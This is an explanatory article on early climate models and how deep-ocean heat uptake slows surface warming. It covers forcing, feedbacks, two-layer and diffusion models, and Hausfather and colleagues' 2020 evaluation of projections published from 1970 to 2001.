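# Early climate models, deep-ocean heat uptake and how to judge long-range forecasts

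## What does a climate model project, and what sets the pace of warming?

A climate model is a set of equations that represents how the Earth gains, stores and loses heat. Scientists use these models to work out how much the planet will warm as people add carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They have published numerical forecasts of global warming since the early 1970s, so anyone can now compare the early forecasts with several decades of measured temperatures.

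Much of the argument about the early forecasts concerns the ocean, which absorbs very large amounts of heat slowly and so delays warming at the surface. Some early models left out this delay, and a common claim is that they therefore projected too much warming. Testing that claim requires a few terms from climate physics, some idea of what the different kinds of model represent, and the observed temperatures.

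### Forcing and feedback

Clouds, bright surfaces such as ice, and aerosols (tiny airborne particles, many of them from pollution) reflect about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The ocean, land and air absorb the rest, and the planet returns that energy to space as thermal radiation, which grows stronger as the planet warms. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, describes two main ways in which people have upset this balance, and is a plain-language companion to the 2021 climate assessment by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Greenhouse gases absorb thermal radiation that would otherwise escape, and aerosols reflect more sunlight, partly by making clouds brighter.

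Radiative forcing measures the size of such a disturbance in watts per square metre. The IPCC defines it as the change in the net flow of radiation, downward minus upward, caused by a change in an external driver such as carbon dioxide, volcanic particles or the Sun's output. A positive forcing warms the planet and a negative one cools it. Recent assessments use "effective" radiative forcing, which also counts the atmosphere's quick adjustments to the disturbance.

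For a doubling of carbon dioxide, Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, gives a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, the figure that the IPCC adopted in its 2001 report. The IPCC's 2021 report raised it to about 3.9. The actual forcing in 2025 was about four-fifths of that. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update that follows the IPCC's methods, put the total from human activity at 3.10 watts per square metre relative to 1750, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83. It breaks down like this:

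| Source of forcing, 1750–2025 | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | +2.37 |
| Methane | +0.57 |
| Ozone | +0.48 |
| Halogenated gases (such as CFCs) | +0.41 |
| Nitrous oxide | +0.23 |
| Aerosols, including their effect on clouds | −0.96 |
| Land use | −0.19 |
| Smaller items (contrails, soot on snow, water vapour in the stratosphere) | +0.19 |

Forster and colleagues estimate that the forcing from aerosols is between −1.58 and −0.40 W/m². Because this range is wide, the total human forcing of the climate so far is not known precisely. This uncertainty affects any comparison between a model and the observed record.

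Forcing starts the warming, but feedbacks determine how far it goes. A feedback is a change caused by warming that then increases or reduces the warming. Melting sea ice amplifies warming by exposing dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. Water vapour, a greenhouse gas, also amplifies warming because warmer air can hold more of it. Clouds are the most uncertain feedback because they change in several ways at once. Low clouds over the subtropical ocean thin out and high clouds rise, and both changes add warmth, while clouds at high latitudes come to hold more water droplets and less ice, which makes them reflect more sunlight. Allan and colleagues expect the net effect of clouds to amplify warming.

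One short equation ties these ideas together:

N = F − λT

Here F is the forcing and T is the warming of the surface. The climate feedback parameter, λ (lambda), is the additional energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming once the feedbacks have acted. Amplifying feedbacks make λ smaller, so the surface has to warm more to offset a given forcing. The remainder, N, is the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which heat builds up in the climate system. Since the 1970s, about 91% of that heat has gone into the ocean.

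### Equilibrium and transient warming

Suppose carbon dioxide doubles from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 560 and stays there. The planet warms until it sheds as much energy as it receives, at which point N is zero and T equals F divided by λ. This final warming is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate in 1896. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3.0 °C and a chance of at least 90% that the true value lies between 2 °C and 5 °C. It based that range on the physics of feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, ancient climates, and statistical links between models and observed changes. With a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre, an ECS of 3.0 °C implies a λ of about 1.3.

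However, the climate takes many centuries to reach equilibrium because the oceans warm so slowly, according to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *Temperature and CO2 briefing note*. Climate scientists therefore also use the transient climate response (TCR). In the standard experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level and doubles in year 70. The TCR is the warming at that point.

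The TCR is smaller than the ECS because N is still well above zero when CO2 has doubled. Some of the forcing is heating the ocean, and surface warming has balanced only the remainder, F minus N. If the ocean were taking up 1.5 watts per square metre at that point (a figure chosen for illustration), a model with an ECS of 3.0 °C would have warmed by about 1.8 °C. A second model with the same ECS but an ocean that took up heat faster would have warmed by less.

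The ECS alone therefore does not determine the pace of warming. The pace depends on how quickly the forcing grows, how much energy the planet sheds per degree of warming, and how much heat the ocean takes in. Ocean heat uptake is currently large. Forster and colleagues estimate an average energy imbalance of 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013–2025, more than a third of the 2025 forcing.

### Three kinds of model

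The simplest models do little more than solve the equation above. An energy balance model computes temperature from incoming and outgoing energy, either for the whole globe or for bands of latitude, and does not simulate winds or currents. A single-column model includes more physics but represents the whole atmosphere as one column of air, divided into layers.

Syukuro Manabe built the best-known single-column model and published its results with Richard Wetherald in 1967. In *5 forecasts early climate models got right*, Jeevanjee (2025) writes that the model projected about 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Manabe and Wetherald themselves reported 2.4 °C with average cloud cover and 2.9 °C under a clear sky. The model also projected that the stratosphere would cool while the surface warmed, and satellite measurements have since confirmed this.

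Atmospheric general circulation models, which came next, divide the air into boxes on a three-dimensional grid and compute how heat, moisture and wind move between them. The 1988 model of James Hansen's group at NASA had boxes of eight degrees of latitude by ten of longitude, in nine layers. Clouds are far smaller than such a box, so modellers approximate them with formulas, and much of the disagreement between models comes from those formulas. Manabe published a warming experiment with a model of this kind in 1975. It covered only part of the globe and had no ocean currents or deep ocean, but it showed the Arctic warming two to three times as much as the rest of the world.

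The third kind, the coupled model, joins a circulating atmosphere to a circulating ocean. Manabe and the oceanographer Kirk Bryan began working on this coupling early, and around 1990 they used a coupled model to simulate global warming with realistic continents and a full-depth ocean. In their simulations, land warmed about 1.5 times as much as the sea, and the water around Antarctica warmed very slowly because the winds there keep drawing up cold water from the depths.

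Climate scientists kept using simple models after they had developed more complex ones. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, based its temperature projections on fairly simple energy balance models. Its third, in 2001, took its headline projection from a simple model adjusted to match the average of seven coupled ones. Simple models also differ in how they treat the ocean. Wallace Broecker of Columbia University, in 1975, and Hansen's group, in 1981, both used energy balance models, but Broecker assumed that the surface warms at once to match the carbon dioxide in the air, while Hansen's group included a delay for the ocean.

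### Projections, scenarios and hindcasts

A climate model cannot forecast the temperature of 2050 by itself, because that temperature depends partly on what people burn before then. Modellers supply a scenario, which is an assumed future path of greenhouse gases and other forcings. The model then produces a projection, which is the warming to expect if the scenario comes true. The IPCC reserves the word "prediction" for an attempt to estimate the actual course of the climate from a particular starting state, for instance over the next season or decade.

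A projection can therefore fail because the model's physics is wrong, so that it warms too much or too little for a given forcing, or because the scenario is wrong, in which case even a perfect model gives the wrong temperature. Broecker's 1975 article, for instance, projected that carbon dioxide would reach 424 parts per million in 2016, but the measured value was 404. That error concerns emissions and the carbon cycle, so it can't be used to judge how strongly his model responded to carbon dioxide.

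The two kinds of error can also cancel. If a model warms 20% too much for a given forcing, and the scenario's forcing is 20% too low, the projected warming is only about 4% too low. Climate scientists call these compensating errors, and comparing temperatures alone cannot detect them.

A hindcast is a model run over years whose outcome the modellers already knew when they built the model. Hausfather explains that a hindcast tests the physics more cleanly than a forecast, because its forcing comes from measurements and estimates of the past rather than a scenario, but that modellers know roughly what the answer should be, which can influence their choices about clouds and aerosols. A forecast avoids this influence, but its errors reflect both the model's physics and guesses about emissions.

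Published graphs often show a model's simulation of the past and its projection as a single line. The models in the IPCC's 2013 report used historical forcings up to 2005 and scenarios from 2006, so matching observations in 1990 is much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than matching them in 2020.

### How far the world has warmed, and how fast

Researchers calculate global mean surface temperature from many local readings. Weather stations record the air temperature over land, and ships and buoys record the water temperature at the sea surface. Researchers express each reading as a difference from the normal value for its place and season, then average the differences over the planet. For models, they more often use the air temperature everywhere, including over the sea, where the simulated air warms slightly faster than the water.

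The mismatch can distort a comparison. Hausfather found that air temperatures in the models of the 2013 report rose 16% faster than observed temperatures between 1970 and 2016. When he combined the models' land air temperatures with their sea surface temperatures, as the observations do, the excess fell to 9%.

Forster and colleagues average four global datasets and measure warming relative to 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for the pre-industrial climate. They find that the decade 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C warmer (range 1.13 to 1.36 °C) and attribute 1.24 °C of that to human activity. Warming in 2025 reached 1.39 °C. That year was the third warmest on record, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*.

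Single years are a poor guide to the trend because of internal variability, the fluctuations that arise within the climate system without any forcing. The most familiar example is the Pacific's swing between warm El Niño and cool La Niña conditions. Observed temperature in 2024 was 0.15 °C above the level that Forster and colleagues attribute to human activity, while in 2022 it was 0.06 °C below. In 2025 it nearly matched the human-caused warming of 1.37 °C.

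Human-caused warming ran at 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C. The observed trend was 0.30 °C per decade, though Forster and colleagues call the close agreement "somewhat coincidental" because internal variability makes observed ten-year trends fluctuate. Over 1980–2020 the typical observed rate was 0.19 °C per decade. They attribute the current rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and to falling aerosol pollution, which had offset part of the warming. The energy imbalance has grown from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025. If warming continues at its current rate, human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

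### The claim about the early models

The claim under examination is that early climate models projected too much warming because they neglected the deep ocean. The physical logic is clear, since setting N to zero in the equation above, with F and λ unchanged, raises the calculated warming. In the worked example, warming at the moment of doubling would be 3.0 °C instead of 1.8 °C. But the claim combines three statements, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

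One possibility is that the early models did run hot. Checking this means comparing each projection with the temperatures recorded after its publication, and deciding what "hot" means. A model may project too much warming overall or too much warming per unit of forcing, and it can do either without the other.

A model can project too much warming by a given date because it leaves out the ocean's delay, because its equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is too high, or because its scenario includes too much greenhouse gas. Separating these causes requires estimating how much each contributed to the error and checking whether models that included the ocean's delay came closer to the observed warming.

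The claim also suggests that long-range forecasters in general tend to leave out slow processes that hold change back, and that people should therefore discount projections made decades ahead. Climate data alone cannot establish this broader lesson. Its strength depends on whether the early models' errors had a cause that other long-range forecasts share, and whether the forecasters could have noticed the omission at the time.

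## How does the deep ocean delay warming at the surface?

The equation N = F − λT gives the rate at which the planet gains heat. How fast the surface warms depends on how much water that heat has to warm. If the heat stayed in the top few tens of metres of the ocean, the surface would come close to equilibrium with the forcing within a decade or two. But much of it passes into the several kilometres of cold water below, so surface warming lags the forcing for decades or centuries.

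### A single layer of water

Wind stirs the top of the ocean into a mixed layer, which has nearly the same temperature throughout. The simplest model that includes time treats this layer as the planet's only store of heat:

C dT/dt = F − λT

Here C is the layer's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the layer by one degree, and dT/dt is the rate at which its temperature rises. The equation omits land and air because they store so little heat by comparison.

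Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4.1 million joules. For a layer 70 metres deep covering the 71% of the Earth that is under the sea, the heat capacity C is about 6.5 watt-years per square metre per degree, averaged over the globe. An extra inflow of one watt per square metre would therefore take about six and a half years to warm the layer by 1 °C.

Suppose that carbon dioxide doubles overnight, with a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, and that λ is 1.23, which gives an ECS of 3.0 °C. At first the surface warms by almost 0.6 °C a year. As it warms it loses more energy to space, so the warming slows as the total approaches 3.0 °C. The response time, which is the time taken to reach 63% of that total, equals C divided by λ, or about five years. The surface reaches 95% of the total after 16 years.

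In the standard experiment, where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, this model lags the equilibrium temperature by about five years and has warmed by about 2.8 °C when carbon dioxide has doubled. The mixed layer alone therefore accounts for very little of the gap between the transient and equilibrium responses.

A deeper mixed layer doesn't change this much. Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1984), in *Climate Sensitivity*, used 110 metres, the global average of the greatest depth that mixing reaches each year. They reasoned that all water stirred during the year has to warm. They also objected to averaging the ocean's heat capacity over the whole globe, as the calculation above does, because in their three-dimensional model the land radiated much of its extra heat to space instead of passing it to the sea. With these choices they calculated a response time of about 10 years for an ECS of 2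 to 3 °C and about 15 years for 4 °C.

### Adding the deep ocean

The two-layer model places a deep layer under the mixed layer. Heat flows between them in proportion to the difference in their warming:

C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

B dD/dt = γ(T − D)

D is the warming of the deep layer, B is its heat capacity, and γ (gamma) is the heat that flows down for each degree of difference, in watts per square metre. The ocean is about 3,700 metres deep on average, so if the deep layer represents all the water below the mixed layer, B is about 50 times as large as C.

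With γ at 0.7, the response to a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide has two stages. In the first, the mixed layer loses heat both to space and to the deep layer. It warms by about 1.9 °C within about a decade and then nearly stops warming. At that point the planet loses 2.4 of the 3.7 watts per square metre to space, and the other 1.3 flow into the deep ocean. That is a lot of energy, but it warms the deep layer by only about 0.4 °C in a century.

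The second stage lasts as long as the deep layer takes to warm. As D rises, the temperature difference shrinks, less heat flows down, and surface warming rises slowly from 1.9 °C towards 3.0 °C. This stage has a response time of about 740 years, by which point the surface has warmed by about 2.6 °C.

The 740-year figure depends on treating the whole deep ocean as one well-stirred tank. If only the next 1,000 metres took part, the response time would be about 200 years. The real ocean has no single response time, because some of its water returns to the surface within decades and some takes far longer. Gebbie (2021), in *Combining Modern and Paleoceanographic Perspectives on Ocean Heat Uptake*, describes the spread of these times, which scientists estimate with circulation models and radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon that decays after the water leaves the surface. Water that was recently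 at the surface is the most common, but the spread has a tail of several thousand years. The ocean's average temperature therefore depends partly on surface conditions many hundreds of years ago.

### A shortcut for steadily rising forcing

Greenhouse gas forcing has grown over many decades, not overnight, and this allows two simplifications. After the first decade or so, the mixed layer stores much less heat than the deep ocean does, so C dT/dt is close to zero. The deep ocean has also barely warmed, so D is close to zero. The first equation of the two-layer model then reduces to:

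F = λT + κT, or T = F/(λ + κ)

The symbol κ (kappa) replaces γ and stands for the ocean heat uptake efficiency, the heat that the ocean takes up for each degree of surface warming. The deep ocean now works like a second outlet for the surface's heat, alongside radiation to space. Because λ and κ have the same units, readers can compare them directly.

Gregory and Forster (2008), in *Transient climate response estimated from radiative forcing and observed temperature change*, tested this relationship on 16 coupled models, using the 1% experiment. The correlation between forcing and warming exceeded 0.98 in almost every model. The average λ was 1.4 ± 0.6 and the average κ was 0.6 ± 0.2, so the models lost a little over twice as much heat to space as to the ocean.

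Gregory and Forster calculated these values from the slope of heat uptake against warming over the 70 years. They also list values that Dufresne and Bony had calculated earlier for ten of the models by dividing the heat uptake around the time of doubling by the warming at that time. Those average about 1.2 for λ and 0.7 for κ. The two methods give different values because the ocean's heat uptake is not exactly proportional to the warming.

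Take F as 3.7, λ as 1.23 and κ as 0.7. The value of λ follows from the IPCC's best estimate of 3.0 °C for the ECS, combined with the older forcing figure of 3.7, and κ is close to the average from Dufresne and Bony's method. Then:

- with the ocean, T = 3.7/(1.23 + 0.7) = 1.9 °C
- without it, T = 3.7/1.23 = 3.0 °C

A model that leaves out the ocean overestimates the warming by 57%. Several models published in the 1970s left it out, and according to Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, this is probably why they warmed strongly for a given forcing.

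The size of the error varies, however. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the overestimate equals κ/λ, so it depends on both the ocean and the feedbacks. With Gregory and Forster's average values, it is 43%. The models in their table range from PCM, an American model with weak amplifying feedbacks, to the medium-resolution version of MIROC3.2, a Japanese model with strong ones.

| | λ | κ | Warming with ocean uptake | Warming without it | Overestimate |
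|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.23 | 0.70 | 1.9 °C | 3.0 °C | 57% |
| PCM | 2.08 | 0.45 | 1.5 °C | 1.8 °C | 22% |
| MIROC3.2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 2.1 °C | 3.8 °C | 84% |

Neglecting the ocean causes the largest error when climate sensitivity is high, because λ is then small and the ocean takes up a larger share of the heat. The error is much smaller in a model with low sensitivity.

### When the shortcut fails

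The formula has no time term, so it implies that temperature responds to forcing instantly. This is a fair approximation when forcing rises steadily for several decades, but a poor one when forcing changes suddenly or stops changing.

A large volcanic eruption is the clearest example of a sudden change. It puts reflective particles into the stratosphere that settle out over a few years. Suppose an eruption produces a forcing of −3 watts per square metre for one year. The shortcut gives a cooling of 1.6 °C. The mixed layer of the two-layer model takes about three years to complete most of its response, so it cools by only about 0.4 °C before the particles are gone.

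Gregory and Forster saw the same thing in simulations of the past century and a half with HadCM3, a coupled model from the UK's Met Office. With only greenhouse gases and human-made aerosols, the correlation between forcing and the average temperature of four runs was above 0.9. It fell to 0.41 when they added volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun, because the model was much warmer in the years after an eruption than the forcing implied. Hausfather and colleagues therefore count only human-caused forcing when they use the shortcut to compare old models with observations.

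The shortcut fails in the opposite way when forcing levels off. If carbon dioxide doubled over 70 years and then stayed constant, warming under the shortcut would stay at 1.9 °C. In the two-layer model, the surface keeps warming towards 3.0 °C as the deep ocean warms and takes up less heat. The efficiency κ must therefore fall, reaching zero at equilibrium.

Even under steadily rising forcing, κ eventually falls. If the 1% experiment continues for another 70 years, carbon dioxide doubles again. The second doubling adds about the same forcing as the first, so it would also add about the same warming if λ and κ were constant. In the 12 models for which Gregory and Forster give the comparison, the second doubling added between 1.1 and 1.5 times as much warming as the first. Part of the reason is that the surface loses heat less readily to a deep ocean that has already begun to warm.

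The shortcut therefore works for periods of several decades in which forcing grows fairly smoothly. Hausfather and colleagues cite earlier studies that place the response to human-caused forcing in the twentieth century within that range.

### How heat gets down

The constants γ and κ summarise a complicated circulation. Warm water is lighter than cold water, so a warm layer does not sink by itself. The thermocline lies under the mixed layer and is several hundred metres thick, and its temperature drops steeply with depth. Heat crosses it by several routes.

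Near Greenland and around Antarctica, cold air chills the surface water until it is dense enough to sink far below the mixed layer. Around Antarctica, growing sea ice leaves salt behind in the water, which makes it even denser. In a warmer climate the sinking water is still cold, but slightly less cold than the water that would have sunk before, so the deep ocean gains heat.

Water also moves down along layers of equal density, which lie hundreds of metres deep in the subtropics and slope up towards the poles until they meet the surface. Winds push surface water into the exposed edges of these layers, and the water then moves down and towards the equator, mostly sideways. This takes little energy because the water doesn't have to pass through water of a different density. Hansen and colleagues (1984) considered this the main route down at lower latitudes.

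Mixing down across the layers is much slower, because it means pushing light water down and lifting heavy water up. Tides and winds supply the energy for this. According to Gebbie, tides put about 3.5 terawatts of mechanical power into the ocean and winds about 3. Only 0.3 to 0.4 terawatts of this goes into maintaining the layering of the deepest water.

The Southern Ocean, which surrounds Antarctica, plays a large part in this delay. As in Manabe and Bryan's simulations, winds there keep drawing up cold deep water, much of which was last at the surface centuries ago. Because this water keeps the surface cool, the surface radiates little extra heat to space, and most of the local forcing goes into the water. The water then flows north and sinks along layers of equal density, carrying the heat with it. In modern coupled models, the seas beyond 50° latitude in both hemispheres cover a fifth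 of the ocean's area and take up about half of its added heat, but they contribute only about 15% of the sea-surface warming.

### Diffusion and upwelling-diffusion

A model with a single column of water has no North Atlantic, winds or sloping layers. To reduce computation, modellers replaced all the routes heat takes into the deep ocean with diffusion, in which heat spreads down the column as it does along a metal bar, flowing faster where the temperature changes more steeply with depth. The diffusion coefficient, k, sets the speed, and the depth that heat reaches grows in proportion to the square root of k × time. If k is one square centimetre per second, heat penetrates about 180 metres in ten years, 560 metres in a century and 1,800 metres in a thousand years.

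The value of k has to come from measurements. Hansen and colleagues assumed in 1984 that a small amount of added heat moves through the ocean like a passive tracer, a substance such as a dye that drifts with the water and does not alter the currents. The atmospheric bomb tests of the mid-twentieth century had provided a tracer with a known starting date by depositing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, on the sea surface. For each station where an ocean survey had measured tritium, the team chose the k that reproduced the depth the tritium had reached.

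The results varied widely from place to place. Where the water just below the mixed layer was strongly layered, k was small, and its correlation with the measure of this stability was 0.85. Extending this relationship to the rest of the ocean gave estimates of k below 0.2 in the eastern tropical Pacific and above 10 in the seas between Greenland and Norway. A single value of about 1 matched the global average reasonably well, and other tracer studies gave values between 1 and 2.

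This estimate agrees well with the coupled models. If the surface warms at a steady rate for 70 years, a diffusing column with k = 1 takes up a global average of about 0.7 watts per square metre per degree of warming. This matches the κ in the worked example, but it comes from bomb-test tritium instead of simulated currents. The column also reproduces the slow decline of κ, which falls as the inverse square root of time, to about 0.5 after 140 years.

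Diffusion alone would eventually warm the deep ocean until the whole column had the same temperature, whereas the real deep ocean is only a few degrees above freezing. An upwelling-diffusion model corrects this by adding a slow upward flow of cold water, typically a few metres a year, and a return flow of sinking water that represents the polar regions. The rising cold water opposes the heat that diffuses downwards, and the balance between them produces a realistic thermocline. The upwelling also limits how far added heat can penetrate by diffusion, so the surface approaches equilibrium sooner than in a column that only diffuses. The result also depends on how much the sinking polar water is assumed to warm.

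Three-dimensional models also used such substitutes. Hansen's group described a "no surprises" ocean, in which currents carry heat sideways exactly as they do today, regardless of warming. In its 1990 report, the IPCC judged it more realistic to treat added heat as a passive tracer carried by three-dimensional currents from an ocean circulation model.

The choice of ocean model can make a large difference to projected warming. In *Climate Simulations for 1951–2050 with a Coupled Atmosphere–Ocean Model*, Sun and Hansen (2003) connected one atmospheric model to two different oceans. One was 1,000 metres deep and passed heat down by diffusion, while the other simulated moving water in layers of nearly constant density. Both gave reasonable agreement with the observed global temperature from 1951 to 2000. But under a scenario of slowly growing forcing for the next 50 years, the model with the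 moving ocean warmed by only 0.3 to 0.4 °C, about half as much as the model with diffusion. Part of this difference came from ECS rather than ocean mixing, since ECS was about 2.4 °C with the moving ocean and 2.8 °C with diffusion. Even so, the models' agreement with past observations was not enough to tell which ocean would give the better forecast for the next 50 years.

### Why a sensitive climate takes longer to warm

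When carbon dioxide doubles suddenly, the initial rate of surface warming depends only on the forcing and the heat capacity. Feedbacks don't affect this rate, because they act only once some warming has occurred. A climate with an ECS of 4 °C therefore starts warming at the same rate as one with an ECS of 2 °C, but must warm twice as much to reach equilibrium. If the mixed layer were the only store of heat, the response time would be twice as long.

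With a deep ocean the difference is larger, because the extra time lets heat reach deeper water, which itself takes time to warm. If heat spreads downward by diffusion, the heated depth grows with the square root of time, and the response time then grows with the square of the ECS. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Climate Response Time* (Hansen and colleagues, Green Energy Times, 2022) gives both rules and adds that heat uptake in the real ocean is more complex than diffusion.

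In the 1984 calculations, the response time rose steeply with ECS. With a 110-metre mixed layer over a diffusing ocean and k equal to 1, it was 27 years for an ECS of 2 °C, 55 years for 3 °C and 102 years for 4.2 °C. The increase is slightly smaller than it would be under the square rule because part of the heat stays in the mixed layer. With k and the mixed-layer depth varying by location, the response time for the 4.2 °C case was 124 years, with times of 20 to 50 years at low latitudes and 200 to 400 years at high latitudes.

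Most earlier studies had given response times between 8 and 25 years. Hansen's group attributed the difference to the lower sensitivities those studies assumed and to their choices about the ocean, such as a thinner mixed layer. One of the studies used a three-dimensional ocean and had an ECS of about 2 °C. Its response time was about 25 years, close to the 27 years that the diffusion model gave for the same sensitivity.

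Hansen, Russell and colleagues examined this dependence with simple models in *Climate Response Times* (1985). They concluded that if the ECS is 3 °C or more, most of the expected warming from the greenhouse gases already in the air had probably not yet happened. A small warming so far was therefore poor evidence that the eventual warming would be small.

In the shortcut formula, past temperatures and forcing determine the sum λ + κ, but not how it divides into λ and κ. In the worked example the sum is 1.93, which gives 1.9 °C of warming at the time of doubling. With that sum, the lowest κ among Gregory and Forster's 16 models, 0.41, implies an ECS of 2.4 °C, and the highest, 0.83, implies an ECS of 3.4 °C. The two climates would have identical temperature records until doubling, but if carbon dioxide then stayed constant, the first would warm by another half a degree and the second by nearly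 one and a half.

The range was much wider in practice because the temperature record was uncertain. In 1984 Hansen's group tried to infer the ECS from the warming between 1850 and 1980, which they took to be about 0.5 °C. Assuming that greenhouse gases had caused all of it, they obtained an ECS between 2.5 and 5 °C. When they allowed the warming to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 °C, the range widened to between 2 and 7 °C. They also ignored aerosols, whose cooling would have raised the estimates further.

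They used the same reasoning to criticise a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had inferred a lower ECS from the same warming. The committee had assumed that the ocean delays warming by 15 years whatever the ECS. This ruled out the possibility that the climate was sensitive but had warmed little because it responds slowly, and so biased the committee's estimate downwards.

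*Analytical solution for the effect of increasing CO2 on global mean temperature* (*Nature*, 1985) also found that the warming of the previous 100 years was compatible with a wide range of sensitivities. It explains why the lag behind equilibrium isn't fixed. The lag depends on how carbon dioxide has risen in the past as well as on the properties of the climate, so a figure calculated for one history doesn't apply to another.

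The warming still to come, often described as "in the pipeline", equals N divided by λ if the forcing stays constant. With the recent energy imbalance of about 1.1 watts per square metre and a λ of 1.3, it would be a little under 0.9 °C. Keeping the forcing constant would require continued emissions, because the ocean and plants keep removing carbon dioxide from the air. The figure is very sensitive to λ. In *Global warming in the pipeline*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2022) used temperature changes between ice ages and warm periods to estimate an ECS of 4 °C or more, with a likely range of 3.5 to 5.5 °C. Their estimate is well above the IPCC's best estimate and implies considerably more warming to come.

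Measuring the heat accumulating in the ocean is the most direct way to tell low sensitivity from strong ocean uptake, because it gives N independently of the surface temperature. Researchers in the early 1980s had no global record of that heat, so they could not use it to check how their models divided the forcing between the ocean and space.

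## Did early climate models overestimate warming?

As a group, the early models did not overestimate warming, although those of the 1970s warmed too much for each unit of forcing. The best evidence is the 2020 study by Hausfather and colleagues, who compared projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Earlier checks mostly covered a single well-known forecast, such as the one Hansen's group published in 1988, or individual IPCC reports, so either side of the argument could easily pick an example that suited it. Hausfather and colleagues set conditions for inclusion and used every projection they could find that met them.

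### The projections and the observations

To qualify, a paper from before the early 1990s had to give global temperatures for at least two future dates, along with the carbon dioxide levels it assumed. Eleven papers met these conditions and supplied 14 projections, because the study uses two from a 1981 paper by Hansen's group and three from the group's 1988 paper. From the mid-1990s modellers worked mostly through the IPCC, so Hausfather and colleagues added the main projections of the IPCC's 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports, for a total of 17. They analysed the 2007 report separately, because ten years of observations were too few to judge it.

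The study mainly tests simple energy balance models, which produced 13 of the 17 projections, including all three from the IPCC reports. The 1988 scenarios and a 1993 projection by Manabe and Ronald Stouffer come from general circulation models.

The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 separate tests. Five of the seven from the 1970s assumed an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 2.3 or 2.4 °C, according to a tabulation by Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist who criticised the study in 2020. Five of the six from the 1980s come from Hansen's group.

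Each comparison starts in the year of publication, so no modeller could have adjusted a model to fit the observations used to test it. It ends in 2017, the last year of the forcing estimates, or earlier if the projection stopped before then. The projections published from 1970 to 1972 run only to 2000, and Broecker's runs to 2010. The comparisons cover between 16 and 40 years.

Hausfather and colleagues took the observed warming from five global temperature datasets. Three came from NASA, the US weather agency NOAA, and the UK Met Office with the University of East Anglia. The other two came from the research group Berkeley Earth and from Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way, who filled gaps in the British record. The team used 1,000 possible histories of the forcing, which together represent the uncertainty about aerosols and other influences. Pairing each history with each dataset gave 5,000 possible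 combinations of past warming and forcing.

One of the four authors, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced the 1981 and 1988 projections, so it matters that outsiders can repeat the analysis. Hausfather and Drake (2019) made the code and data public, and McKitrick used the data in his criticism.

### Two measures and a skill score

The simplest measure is warming over time, which compares the projected trend in degrees per decade with the observed trend over the same years. To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated the implied transient climate response, or implied TCR:

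implied TCR = F2x × ΔT/ΔF

F2x is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. ΔT/ΔF is the warming for each additional watt per square metre, which they took from the slope of the best-fit line of temperature against human-caused forcing. If temperature rises by 0.19 °C and forcing by an illustrative 0.4 watts per square metre each decade, the implied TCR is about 1.8 °C.

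In the shortcut formula T = F/(λ + κ), the ratio ΔT/ΔF equals 1/(λ + κ). Comparing a model's implied TCR with observations therefore tests its feedbacks (λ) and ocean heat uptake (κ) together, and cannot show which of them is wrong.

Hausfather and colleagues called a projection "consistent" with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures its error against that of a forecast of no warming at all. For a single trend the score works out as:

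skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

A perfect projection scores 1, and a forecast of no change scores 0. A projection that misses the observed trend by 30% scores 0.7, whether it is too high or too low. The score for implied TCR works the same way.

### The results

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time. Four projected too much warming: the economist William Nordhaus's 1977 projection, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson's 1981 projection, and two of the three 1988 scenarios. Three projected too little: Ichtiaque Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection, one of the two 1981 projections by Hansen's group, and the third 1988 scenario.

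Fourteen of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on implied transient climate response (TCR), two were too high and one was too low. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

| Published | Projections | Consistent on warming over time | Consistent on implied TCR | Average skill, warming over time | Average skill, implied TCR |
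|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 7 | 5 (1 too warm, 1 too cool) | 5 (1 too high, 1 too low) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 1980s | 6 | 1 (3 too warm, 2 too cool) | 5 (1 too high) | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 1990–2001 (three IPCC reports and the 1993 projection) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| All | 17 | 10 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The averages in the table come from the median scores that Hausfather and colleagues list for each projection. Their own reported average is 0.69 on both measures. For warming over time, that figure appears to include the 2007 report. Without that report, the average is 0.70.

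The 1980s projections did worst on temperature, partly because three of the six were Hansen's 1988 scenarios. His group designed two of those as high and low extremes, which could not both come true. In eight of the 17 projections, forcing grew significantly faster or more slowly than observed. After adjusting for this, five of the 1980s projections were consistent with observations, up from one.

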